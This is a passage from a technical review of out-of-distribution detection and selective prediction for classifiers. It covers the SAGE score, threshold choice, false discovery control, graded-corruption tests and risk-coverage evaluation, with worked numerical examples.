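The number of parameters explains little of this. It matters more whether the inputs to the fit show which class an image resembles. If the street numbers in SVHN happen to lie near the "truck" class, a model with access to class identity may learn that "near truck" means OOD. This rule works on more street numbers but fails on textures. To test this, Lee and Kang gave the same kind of linear model the distances to all classes, either in their original order or sorted by size, which hides which distance belongs to which class. With 13 inputs to the model on ImageNet, the gap between the two tests was 0.115 with the original order and 0.023 after sorting.

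A formula describes the gap for linear combinations. After whitening, let $\Delta$ be the vector from the average familiar input to the average input of the tested OOD dataset, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $\Delta$ and the average direction of the other OOD datasets. The loss in separation, measured in standard deviations, is

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

Suppose $\Delta$ has length 2 and $\theta$ is 60 degrees. A fit that includes this dataset points along $\Delta$ and gets a separation of 2, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. A fit on the other datasets alone gets a separation of $2\cos 60° = 1$, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Across 274 combinations of model and input features on ImageNet, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured gaps.

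Lee and Kang didn't test SAGE's three signals. Fitting weights for these would probably inflate the results only modestly, because none of the signals indicates which class an image resembles. But fitting may not help much. In the table, the linear fit on four summaries did worse on new datasets than the score with nothing fitted. Tuning a single constant on one OOD dataset reserved for tuning didn't inflate the results, but it hardly improved them either. Fitted weights are best tested on an entire type of shift that was left out of the fitting, such as all the blurred images. The small network that Ray trained to combine scores doesn't meet this standard on SVHN or noise, because it was trained on examples of both.

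Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, use known OOD examples more cautiously. Their method re-weights conformal p-values with these examples, which can improve detection, while the comparison with familiar data still controls false alarms. If new OOD inputs differ from the known ones, the method may miss more of them, but the false-alarm guarantee for familiar inputs still holds.

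### What a single number leaves out

Even a well-chosen combination discards information. A SAGE score of 0.2 could come from exceedance probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, or from 0.008, 1 and 1. In the second case, only one signal is abnormal. If it is the reconstruction error, the image may be noisy and worth retaking. If it is the confidence, the image may be an ambiguous digit that a person should read.

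In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) argue that this limits every scalar score. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, they applied several detectors to flipped images, adversarially altered images, butterflies, handwritten digits and other OOD inputs. The detectors generally separated these from familiar images, but the scores for different kinds of OOD input overlapped heavily, and identifying the kind from the score was much less accurate.

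They also prove a general version for any score that can give different inputs the same value. Moving probability between inputs with equal scores changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores. Doing this in two ways gives two different OOD distributions that no threshold on the score can tell apart from each other or from the training data.

The theorem is a weaker argument against scalar scores than it seems, because the same construction works for any list of numbers that doesn't completely identify the input. Three signals therefore have blind spots too, though fewer. The experiments are better evidence. Jaziri and colleagues' alternative, DISC, compares an image with a diffusion model's reconstructions at many noise levels and keeps a vector of similarity measures. It matched or beat leading detectors at ordinary OOD detection and could also classify the type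 of shift. SAGE's users can get part of this benefit without further computation by storing the three exceedance probabilities with the combined score. They can then use the score to decide whether to withhold a prediction and the probabilities to decide what to do next.

### Choosing the threshold

Schreyer and colleagues tried SAGE thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2 and leave the choice to the user. Sun and colleagues follow the more common rule of accepting 95% of familiar inputs. For a SAGE-type score, this rule puts the threshold at the fifth percentile of the held-out scores. That percentile would be 0.12 if the signals were independent and 0.05 if they were identical.

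As in the ten-input example, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector is the kNN distance that Sun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. Its average FPR95 was 29.15%.

- Of the 9,900 familiar inputs, 5% are flagged, which is 495 false alarms.
- Of the 100 OOD inputs, about 71 are flagged and 29 pass.

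The system therefore flags about 566 inputs, of which 71, or one in eight, are OOD. Of the 9,434 inputs that pass, 0.3% are OOD, compared with 1% of all inputs. The next table shows the same calculation for other mixtures.

| OOD inputs among 10,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct | OOD inputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 507 | 7 | 1.4% | 3 |
| 100 | 566 | 71 | 12.5% | 29 |
| 2,000 | 1,817 | 1,417 | 78% | 583 |

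Every row uses the same detector and threshold. When OOD inputs are rare, almost all flags are false alarms, and reviewers may stop taking the flags seriously. Most flags are right when OOD inputs are common, but the detector still misses hundreds of those inputs.

A threshold is worthwhile if catching the OOD inputs justifies the extra reviews. In the middle row, reviewers examine 566 inputs to find 71 OOD inputs, or about eight reviews for each one found. If missing an OOD input is worse than doing eight reviews, this filter is better than none. A misread scan is probably much worse than eight reviews, while a mislabelled holiday photograph is probably less serious. Two thresholds can be compared in the same way, by dividing the extra reviews by the extra OOD inputs found. These comparisons require estimates of how common OOD inputs are and what fraction the detector catches, which varies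 with the kind of OOD input.

When inputs arrive in batches, the user can control the share of false flags more directly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch from lowest to highest and finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $iq/m$. It then flags the $i$ inputs with the lowest p-values. Here $q$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong.

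Take a batch of ten with $q = 0.1$, in which the lowest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.035 and 0.045 and the others are above 0.1. The first four limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure flags two inputs. A fixed cutoff of 0.05 would flag four. Conformal p-values within a batch aren't independent, because they share one reference set, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate, on average over reference sets. They also show that Fisher's method can fail when it pools the p-values of many inputs to test whether a batch contains any outliers, because it ignores this dependence.

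Stricter control requires more held-out data. To flag 50 of 10,000 inputs with $q = 0.2$, the procedure needs p-values of 0.001 or less, which require at least 999 held-out inputs. To flag only ten, it needs p-values of 0.0002 or less, which require at least 4,999.

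## Testing the score on corruptions of rising severity

A threshold based on held-out familiar inputs controls false alarms, but it doesn't show how the score responds as inputs become less familiar. A severity test measures this. It damages familiar inputs by known amounts and checks whether the score and the predictor's error rise together:

1. Take labelled inputs that played no part in training the models or setting the threshold.
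2. Apply each corruption to the same inputs at five or more strengths. For a random corruption such as noise, scale one fixed pattern per input, so that only the strength changes.
3. Put the clean copies through the same saving, resizing and normalising steps as the corrupted ones.
4. At each strength, compute every signal, the combined score and the predictor's error rate.
5. Plot these against strength, with a separate curve for each corruption.

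AUROC is convenient for the vertical axis because it puts all the scores on the same scale. Here it is the probability that a random corrupted input scores as less similar to the training data than a random clean one, so it starts at 0.5 at zero severity. The table shows invented results for three scores on one corruption.

| Strength | Classifier's error | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
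| 0 | 2% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 35% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Score A rises at every step, roughly in line with the error. Score B saturates too early. A filter using it would reject nearly every image at strength 2, although the classifier still reads 94% of them correctly. The raw score may keep rising after the AUROC reaches 1, so its median is worth plotting too. Score C moves the wrong way at first. At strength 3, it tends to rate damaged images as more familiar than clean ones, although the error is more than seven times as high.

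The curves should also agree across corruptions. If noise and blur each raise the error to 15%, but the AUROC is 0.90 for noise and 0.55 for blur, noisy images will be flagged far more often than blurred ones at the same threshold, even though both corruptions are equally harmful. Even if the averages agree perfectly, the score may not distinguish the images the classifier misreads from those it reads correctly. Testing that requires comparing the scores of the two groups within each corruption strength.

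### Standard sets of graded corruptions

The best-known test sets come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet's validation images, at five strengths each. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. They built these sets to test classifiers, and their summary measure for a classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ is

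$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at strength $s$. Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. However, the sum discards the shape of the curve. Error rates of 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40% have the same total as 20% at every strength, so a severity test needs the five separate values.

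Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions because it would make a model look more robust than it is. They cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur didn't prepare a network for others. They supply four extra corruptions for development, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. If a detector's $k$ or weights are tuned on damaged images, it is also sensible to test it on different corruptions.

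ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every noisy image also has slight compression damage. A sensitive score might respond to this damage, which is one reason for step 3.

Severity levels also aren't comparable across corruptions. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) matched the strengths of six new corruptions to the older ones by comparing clean and corrupted versions of 500 images per dataset, but the new corruptions were still often harsher at strength 5. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C visibly drops from strength 3 for Gaussian noise, but only from strength 4 for shot noise, which imitates random variation in the light reaching a sensor. It leaves out strength 5 because the damage often hides the object. The correct label may then be impossible to recover, so the test no longer measures only covariate shift.

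### SAGE's test

Schreyer and colleagues applied eight transformations to 8,000 held-out MNIST images: horizontal and vertical flips, inversion of black and white, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise at two strengths (standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.8), and elastic distortion at two strengths (settings of 50 and 200). For CIFAR-10 they added solarising, which inverts only the bright pixels, and posterising to four brightness levels per colour. None of these transformations appeared in the autoencoders' training data.

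A low SAGE score means that an input is dissimilar to the training data. On MNIST, the mean score was 0.444 for training images, 0.441 for test images and 0.075 for transformed images. Inverted and very noisy digits had the lowest scores. Strongly distorted digits moved much farther from the originals in the latent space than mildly distorted ones, which stayed close. On CIFAR-10, horizontally flipped photographs scored much like unflipped ones, which is appropriate because flipping a photograph doesn't change what object it shows.

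The pooled mean of 0.075 shows that the transformed images look unfamiliar overall, but it shows little about how the score changes with severity. If the mildly distorted digits averaged 0.39 and the other seven groups averaged 0.03, the pooled mean would still be 0.075. A high score for mild distortion would be right if the classifier still read those digits correctly. But Schreyer and colleagues report the separate classifier's performance mainly on the pooled images, where its F1 score fell from 99% to 76%. They give no curve of classifier error against distortion strength to compare with the score.

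Blur lowered the reconstruction error of CIFAR-10 images, so that signal alone failed to flag them, and SAGE rejected them because of the other two signals. But the test used only one fairly strong blur. Suppose a milder blur gives exceedance probabilities of 0.9 for reconstruction error and 0.3 for each of the other signals. The combined score is then 0.43, about what a familiar image gets. Mild blur is therefore the case most worth adding to the test.

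The other failure, in which the classifier was fully confident about pure colour noise, involved images that had not been normalised. Normalisation subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation. It is easy to forget when deploying a model, so omitting it belongs in a severity test alongside damage to the image.

For Abalone, Schreyer and colleagues added weak or strong noise, inverted the features, dropped one or three of them, and doubled or halved all the measurements. Most of the altered rows scored well below the training data. Doubling or halving the measurements without changing the label, the number of rings, alters the relationship between them. A halved old abalone might resemble an ordinary young one, and the predictor would then give too few rings without the score indicating a problem. Its weight would at least look wrong for its length, since a real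 abalone half as long weighs roughly an eighth as much.

### Flipped digits that read as other digits

A 5 flipped in either direction can look like a 2, and a flipped 2 can look like a 5. Schreyer and colleagues call these images "imposters". They acknowledge that SAGE can't detect imposters, and they removed them from their later analysis.

Removing the imposters has little effect on the average score. The held-out images are balanced across the ten digits, so flipping the 2s and 5s both ways produces about 3,200 imposters among 64,000 transformed images, or 5%. The figure captions still give a total of 64,000, which suggests that the mean of 0.075 includes the imposters. If they score like ordinary test digits, removing them would lower the mean only to about 0.056.

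The effect on errors could be much larger. Suppose a filter accepts 20% of the other 60,800 transformed images and the classifier mislabels 5% of those, making 608 errors in 12,160 predictions. If all 3,200 imposters also pass and the classifier labels each as the digit it now resembles, the total rises to 3,808 errors in 15,360 predictions, an error rate of about 25%.

One argument for the removal is that a 5 that now looks like a 2 has become a 2, so its original label no longer applies. But the analysis kept flipped 4s and 7s, which are no longer proper digits either. It therefore included unreadable flips, which a good score should reject, and dropped the flips that SAGE can't detect. It is fairest to report the groups separately, as the paper's supplement does for flips that leave a digit readable, make it unreadable or turn it into another digit.

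Schreyer and colleagues found no imposters in CIFAR-10 and expect them to be rare in more complex images. How rare they are depends on the task as much as on the images. A mirrored knee X-ray looks like an ordinary X-ray of the other knee, so a model that reports which knee is injured would name the wrong one, and a similarity score would have nothing unusual to detect.

### How much two strengths can show

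The abstract describes SAGE as "robust to transformations of increasing severity", which presumably means that it keeps detecting them as they get stronger. Noise and elastic distortion each have two strengths, so their curves have three points including the clean images. The curves for all other image transformations have only two points.

Three points are enough to show that stronger damage lowers the score, but not to rule out a reversal at mild strengths. They also show little about where the score saturates, which is a concern because so many transformed digits scored at or near zero.

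Image size is another limitation. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), a forerunner of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that results on corrupted 32 × 32 images didn't predict robustness on larger ones. That finding is about classifiers, but SAGE's images are no bigger, so its scores may not carry over to larger images either. Schreyer also acknowledges that the dissertation doesn't benchmark SAGE exhaustively on realistic shifts.

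The evidence therefore supports only the claim that, on small images, SAGE separates badly damaged images from clean ones and puts two strengths of two corruptions in the right order. Running it on CIFAR-10-C would be an easy next step, since that set provides five strengths of each corruption for the same photographs.

### Network ensembles under growing corruption

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger severity test on output probabilities. They used 16 corruption types at five strengths on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and compared a single network, temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten networks and several approximate Bayesian methods. They mainly asked whether confidence falls in step with accuracy, and measured this by calibration error.

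Accuracy and calibration got worse with rising severity for every method. Temperature scaling was well calibrated at low severity, but its calibration error grew considerably at higher severity. The ensemble had the highest accuracy under corruption and the lowest calibration error at high severity. Five networks gave most of the benefit, although the improvement continued up to 50.

The ranking of methods can also change with severity. Ovadia and colleagues corrupted advertising data by replacing each categorical feature with a random value at a set probability, a form of graded corruption that also works for other tabular data. Ensembles gave the best probabilities at most levels, but above 60% replacement dropout did best. Dropout averages several predictions from one network, randomly switching off some of its units each time.

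In their MNIST tests, a Bayesian network did best on rotated and shifted digits, even though it was the least accurate on clean ones. That method was difficult to get working on ImageNet, and the ranking of methods on MNIST didn't match the rankings on other datasets, so relying on digits alone can be misleading.

Later work complicates the explanation for the ensemble's success. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network and found no improvement at medium and high corruption strengths. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights in most layers, but the network still has far fewer weights than an ensemble of ten. The wider network that Abe and colleagues tested did match an ensemble's benefits, but it already had nearly the same Brier score as the ensemble. Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't always rise with shift, either. In the graph-network experiments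 described earlier, the members' predictions continued to agree as their errors grew.

### Artefacts in brain scans

Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2024), in *Enhancing Reconstruction-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Brain MRI*, tested a reconstruction score on finer steps of severity. They trained autoencoders on scans of healthy brains and added ten kinds of artefact to 1,600 held-out slices, with up to ten strengths for each setting. Their score averages, over two autoencoders, two measures of how much an input differs from its reconstruction. One measure compares local contrast, and the other compares features from a pretrained network.

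Every artefact raised the average score significantly, but the score followed severity closely for only some. The table gives rank correlations between the score and the artefact's setting, where 1 means a stronger setting always gives a higher score.

| Artefact | Setting | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Width | 0.962 |
| Bias field (uneven brightness) | Coefficients | 0.956 |
| Ghosting (faint repeated outlines) | Number of ghosts | 0.864 |
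| Ghosting | Intensity | 0.184 |
| Noise | Standard deviation | 0.745 |
| Elastic distortion | Maximum displacement | 0.581 |
| Patient motion | Rotation | 0.241 |
| Patient motion | Translation | 0.091 |
| Circular lesion | Radius | 0.518 |
| Circular lesion | Brightness | −0.123 |

The blur result is the opposite of SAGE's, where blur lowered the reconstruction error. The contrast measure probably explains part of the difference. For local standard deviations $\sigma$ in the input and $\hat\sigma$ in the copy, it is

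$$1 - \frac{2\sigma\hat\sigma + 0.0009}{\sigma^2 + \hat\sigma^2 + 0.0009}$$

If both are 0.10, the result is zero. If blur halves $\sigma$ to 0.05 but the decoder still reconstructs tissue with its usual contrast, the result rises to 0.19. Squared pixel error has no such term and can fall when an image loses detail. Huijben and colleagues didn't report plain pixel error on the blurred scans, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the measure from that of the model.

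A score can detect a corruption without measuring its severity. Scans with motion had high scores, but the amount of motion hardly affected the score. The test may be at fault, because adding motion, noise, ghosting or spikes also changed the brightness of the empty background, which the autoencoders reconstructed badly. The score may therefore have been responding to a side effect that was present even at low strengths. Checking the error maps, as Huijben and colleagues did, is a good way to find such problems.

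Other weak correlations can be explained by the design of the test rather than a flaw in the score. A lesion's brightness isn't a scale of severity, because both very dark and very bright lesions can stand out from grey tissue. Each slice also seems to have received only one strength of each artefact, so ordinary differences between slices weaken the correlations. Applying every strength to every slice would avoid this.

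### When there is no single scale of shift

Some researchers have tried to measure how difficult a shift is instead of relying on the corruption's settings. In *HYBOOD*, Lee, Ahn and Choe (2025) trained a generative model on clean images and ranked types of corruption by three measures. Two compare the latent values of corrupted and training images, and the third measures image complexity. They added each type's three ranks, and a low total means a difficult corruption.

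Fog ranked as the hardest MNIST corruption with a total of 10, followed by impulse noise and stripes with 13 each. Impulse noise was hardest on CIFAR-10. Classification performance was generally lowest on the corruptions near the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking, which supports the ranking, although the classifier's F1 score was only 0.68 even on clean images.

Rescaling was the easiest MNIST corruption, with a total of 46. Untouched digits had 43, so the method ranked rescaled digits as less corrupted than clean ones. Both latent measures correctly put the rescaled digits slightly farther from the training data, but the complexity measure reversed the order because rescaled digits were the simplest images in the test. Lee and colleagues rank types of corruption rather than strengths, but their result shows how one measure that changes in the wrong direction can make a combined score wrong.

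Their model also placed foggy digits farther from MNIST than it placed Fashion-MNIST's clothing images. A high score therefore doesn't show whether an input is a badly damaged digit or not a digit at all.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare deciding when an image becomes OOD to the sorites paradox, in which a heap loses grains one by one with no clear point where it stops being a heap. They therefore measure degrees of shift. They split CLIP's embedding of an image into a semantic half and a covariate half, using a transformation learned from text descriptions that vary either the object or the style. They then assign the image one of eight levels of semantic shift and one of eight levels of covariate shift, based on its distance from the ImageNet training classes in each half.

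The test images for the ResNet50-based detectors were real photographs from a larger version of ImageNet and generated images in styles such as papercut and pixel art. The table gives the average change in AUROC per level.

| Detector | Real, semantic | Real, covariate | Generated, semantic | Generated, covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | +0.066 | −0.022 | +0.033 | +0.017 |
| Softmax confidence | +0.056 | −0.020 | +0.023 | +0.002 |
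| Mahalanobis distance | +0.035 | −0.020 | +0.027 | +0.029 |

On real photographs, kNN distance responded most strongly to semantic shift, but larger covariate shifts made the images score as more familiar, and AUROC fell by about 0.15 over seven steps. On generated images, covariate shift had the opposite effect. Long and colleagues suggest that moderate style changes hide the features that reveal a new class, while extreme styles are unfamiliar in themselves.

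They want a detector to respond strongly to semantic shift and weakly to covariate shift. A user who wants warnings about blur or a new camera needs the covariate slope to be positive, so the fall on real photographs is a problem for that purpose. The way the levels were filled doesn't explain the fall, because few photographs combined a large covariate shift with a small semantic one, and leaving out those sparse groups should have raised the AUROC at high covariate levels. Still, each level contains different images, and generated images carry traces of the generator, so neither set isolates severity as cleanly as damaging the same image in steps would.

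### New hospitals, cameras and classes

A synthetic corruption changes one property of an image by a known rule, whereas a new hospital can change the scanner, its settings, how patients are positioned and the patients themselves, all at once. Schreyer lists lighting, camera angle, imaging technology and patients' characteristics among the reasons that skin-cancer models fail on images from other clinics. These differences can occur without making an image look damaged, so a score that tracks noise perfectly could miss them. The accuracy-prediction methods in *ODP-Bench* had a similar weakness on natural shifts.

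Corruption curves provide no evidence about semantic shift, in which inputs belong to new classes. A sharp, well-lit photograph of an unfamiliar animal has no damage to measure, and adding noise to photographs of familiar animals never produces an unfamiliar one. Semantic shift needs a separate test, with some classes left out of training.

A user with images from several hospitals or cameras can also leave one source out of training, then compare the scores and error rate on its images with the corruption curves. If the classifier makes as many errors on those images as on images with strength-3 noise, but their scores are similar to those of clean images, the score misses this kind of shift, even if it tracks noise well.

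## Filtering inputs before prediction

A filter scores each input before the predictor runs and rejects those that are too unfamiliar. With SAGE, these are the inputs that score below the threshold. The filter needs only the input, so it can run before any predictor.

A system that refuses inputs also needs a way to deal with them. Philipsen and Moeslund (2020), in *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, planned a filter for a slaughterhouse model that predicts how to position a cutting tool. They suggest setting the threshold by the largest acceptable error or by how much human help is available. The system can ask a person about a refused input and add the answer to the training set, so that the model can handle similar inputs later. In their data, an autoencoder's reconstruction error rose with distance to the nearest training sample, but this is only indirect evidence about errors in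 tool placement.

Refused inputs shouldn't count as successes, or a filter that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) assigns them to a radiologist and counts them as neither diagnosed nor correctly classified.

### Risk at a given coverage

Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk, the error rate among the accepted predictions. The risk-coverage curve shows all of these pairs:

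1. Run the predictor on every input in a labelled test set and mark each prediction right or wrong.
2. Sort the inputs from most to least similar to the training data.
3. For each $k$ from 1 to $N$, compute the share of wrong predictions among the first $k$ inputs and plot it at coverage $k/N$.

If $e_{(i)}$ is 1 when the prediction for the $i$-th input in this order is wrong and 0 otherwise, the risk is

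$$R\!\left(\frac{k}{N}\right) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}$$

In the ten-input example from the first section, the classifier misread the digits with scores of 30, 90 and 100, which rank fourth, ninth and tenth from lowest to highest.

| Inputs kept | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 12.5% | 22% | 30% |

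The risk jumps at the fourth input, where the prediction is wrong, and then falls as correct predictions are added. The curve is always noisiest at low coverage, because the risk there is calculated from few predictions.

Random rejection is the simplest baseline. It removes right and wrong answers in proportion, so its expected risk equals the overall error rate, here 30%, at every coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this flat line as one end of a scale and the best possible order, with all the errors last, as the other. The area under the curve, computed here as the average risk over the ten coverages, is 0.141 for the example, 0.300 for random rejection and 0.065 for the best order. The example is therefore 32% of the way from the best order to random rejection.

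The area depends heavily on errors among the most familiar inputs. Moving the misread digit from fourth place to first would raise its contribution from 0.110 to 0.293. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, therefore prefer the generalised risk, which divides the accepted errors by all $N$ inputs, including refused ones. It estimates the chance that an incoming input will receive a wrong answer. The same move would raise the digit's contribution to this measure's area only from 0.07 to 0.10. The choice of measure substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets. However, generalised risk falls whenever a filter refuses more inputs, even at random, so we should compare filters at the same coverage.

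### Rejecting by the predictor's own confidence

A stronger baseline is to run the predictor on every input and discard the predictions with the lowest softmax confidence. This needs no second model or stored embeddings.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared the options on the 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, of which a ResNet18 misclassified 708. It measured the distance from each image's embedding to the centre of its predicted class. A logistic regression combined this distance with confidence and entropy. The table gives the number of errors among the accepted predictions. The random-rejection column shows the number expected at the overall error rate of 7.08%.

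| Images kept | Random rejection | Confidence | Distance | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 354 | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 70% | 496 | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 80% | 566 | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 90% | 637 | 283 | 461 | 286 |

Rejecting inputs by distance worked far better than rejecting them at random, but far worse than rejecting them by confidence. Combining distance with confidence let more errors through at every coverage level than using confidence alone. These results come from one training run on undamaged images, and Gogulapati acknowledges that a kNN distance might do better than the simple distance used here.

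Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested kNN distance on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet. Seventy-five came from ImageNet-C, and the other two contained difficult natural photographs and artistic renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
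| kNN distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

CANARY is their own combination. It removes the directions in which the embeddings vary most, then measures the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class, using only images that the network classified correctly. It converts this distance and the confidence to ranks, $s_r$ and $s_m$, and computes

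$$S = w\ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

With $w = 0.5$, this would rank inputs like a two-signal version of SAGE's geometric mean. But the best weights on confidence were between 0.70 and 0.95, whereas SAGE weights its three signals equally. Even with a tuned weight, the distance added less than 0.01 to the AUROC. Shin and Kim explain that an ordinary distance mostly measures how well an image fits its class, which the confidence already reflects.

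Their test is somewhat unfavourable to distance. Each of the 75 corrupted sets contains one corruption at one strength, so the test doesn't measure how well a score separates badly damaged images from mildly damaged ones. A real stream of inputs may contain both, as well as classes absent from training, for which every answer is wrong. Pohland and Tomlin found that kNN distance detected these classes better than confidence did in two of their three datasets.

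A system can therefore use two thresholds, refusing an input if it is too unfamiliar or if the prediction is too uncertain. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates pairs of thresholds by taking the lowest risk that any pair achieves at each coverage. This estimate is optimistic because a user has to choose the pair before seeing the answers. Regression networks usually have no softmax confidence to use instead, and in MOOD, withholding predictions based on an OOD score achieved at most 37% of the possible gain.

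### Choosing a threshold for risk

The rule from the section on thresholds, which accepts 95% of familiar inputs, doesn't limit how many accepted answers are wrong. Setting such a limit requires labelled examples. On 1,000 labelled images, one of Gogulapati's entropy thresholds accepted 846, with 15 errors, or 1.8%. Such a low error rate could be due to chance, so the method computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate among accepted images, corrected for the 315 rules considered. The bound was 4.03%, below the 5% target. On the test images, this threshold accepted 84.8% with an error rate of 2.05%.

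With a weaker score, the filter must reject more inputs to meet the target. With the same 1,000 labelled images, distance met the target only at 62% coverage. With 250 labelled images, confidence still met it at 71% coverage, but no distance threshold did. The guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so it doesn't cover the shifts that an OOD filter is meant to catch.

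### SAGE with a separate predictor

Schreyer and colleagues tested SAGE as an input filter for predictors that were not used to compute the score. For images, these were networks already trained on the same dataset. The table gives their performance on the transformed test images.

| Dataset | Predictor | No filter | With filter | SAGE threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
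| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are average precision, and the MNIST figures probably are too. The paper's text calls the MNIST figures F1 scores, but its methods and figure legends describe average precision for the same test. Average precision treats each image as ten yes-or-no questions, one per class, and ranks all the image-class pairs by the predictor's probabilities. At each true label in the ranking, it takes the share of pairs up to that point that are correct, then averages these shares. A value of 0.90 therefore doesn't mean that the network classifies 90% of the digits correctly.

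For Abalone, the predictor was a random forest. Its root mean squared error fell as the threshold rose, both on the transformed rows and on the original training and test rows.

The main results don't report coverage, the share of inputs kept. Most transformed digits score at or near zero, so even a threshold of 0.05 would probably exclude most of them. The supplement plots accuracy and coverage against thresholds up to 0.8, which is enough to construct a risk-coverage curve.

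The supplement also compares SAGE with each of its three signals and finds that the separate classifier is more accurate with SAGE. But it uses equal thresholds rather than equal coverage. As shown earlier, the same threshold refuses fewer training images with SAGE than with a single signal, and the difference on damaged images is unknown. The comparison also includes images without normalisation, which were chosen to demonstrate overconfidence and so put the confidence signal at a disadvantage. That signal comes from SAGE's own small classifier, so the test doesn't show whether SAGE works better than the ResNet's own confidence.

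Schreyer acknowledges that a filter built separately from the predictor can reject inputs that the predictor would have handled correctly. One proposed remedy is to train SAGE with information about which of the predictor's answers were wrong, but this ties the filter to one predictor.

### How a filter can look better than it is

Suppose a model classifies the 800 clean inputs in a test set with 95% accuracy and the 200 corrupted ones with 50% accuracy. A filter keeps a random 90% of the clean inputs and a random 20% of the corrupted ones.

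| | Clean | Corrupted | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct without filter | 760 (95%) | 100 (50%) | 860 (86%) |
| Inputs kept | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Correct among those kept | 684 (95%) | 20 (50%) | 704 (92.6%) |

Accuracy rises from 86% to 92.6% only because the filter changes the mix of the two groups. The model is no better on either group, and the filter doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within a group. It still benefits the user by reducing wrong answers from 140 to 56, but it also withholds 156 correct answers.

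The gain depends on how many corrupted inputs the tester included. With 980 clean inputs and 20 corrupted ones, the same filter would raise accuracy only from 94.1% to 94.8%. The gain measured on a test set that is one-fifth or entirely corrupted is therefore a poor estimate of the gain in ordinary use.

A fair report gives coverage and accuracy for each group separately. It can also include a matched random baseline, which refuses the same share of each group as the filter but chooses the inputs at random. In the example, accuracy must exceed 92.6% to show that a filter detects individual errors.

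SAGE's CIFAR-10 result has this problem because the transformed set pools ten transformations, including horizontal flips, which score like ordinary photographs and are presumably easy to classify. A filter that keeps the flips and rejects the noisy images would raise average precision even if it couldn't identify errors within either group. The improvements on unaltered test data are better evidence in this respect, because there was no damaged group to remove. On MNIST, however, the classifier already scored 0.99 on the unaltered images, so there was little room to improve.

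In regression, a filter can also lower the error just by rejecting inputs with unusual target values. Suppose four abalones have 8, 10, 12 and 20 rings, and a model predicts 10 for all of them. Its root mean squared error is 5.2, but if a filter rejects the abalone with 20 rings, the error falls to 1.6. Since SAGE may give low scores to abalones with many predicted rings, as discussed earlier, part of its improvement on Abalone could arise this way. Comparing the random forest with a constant prediction on the same accepted rows would show how much of the improvement does.

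### Skin lesions from five countries

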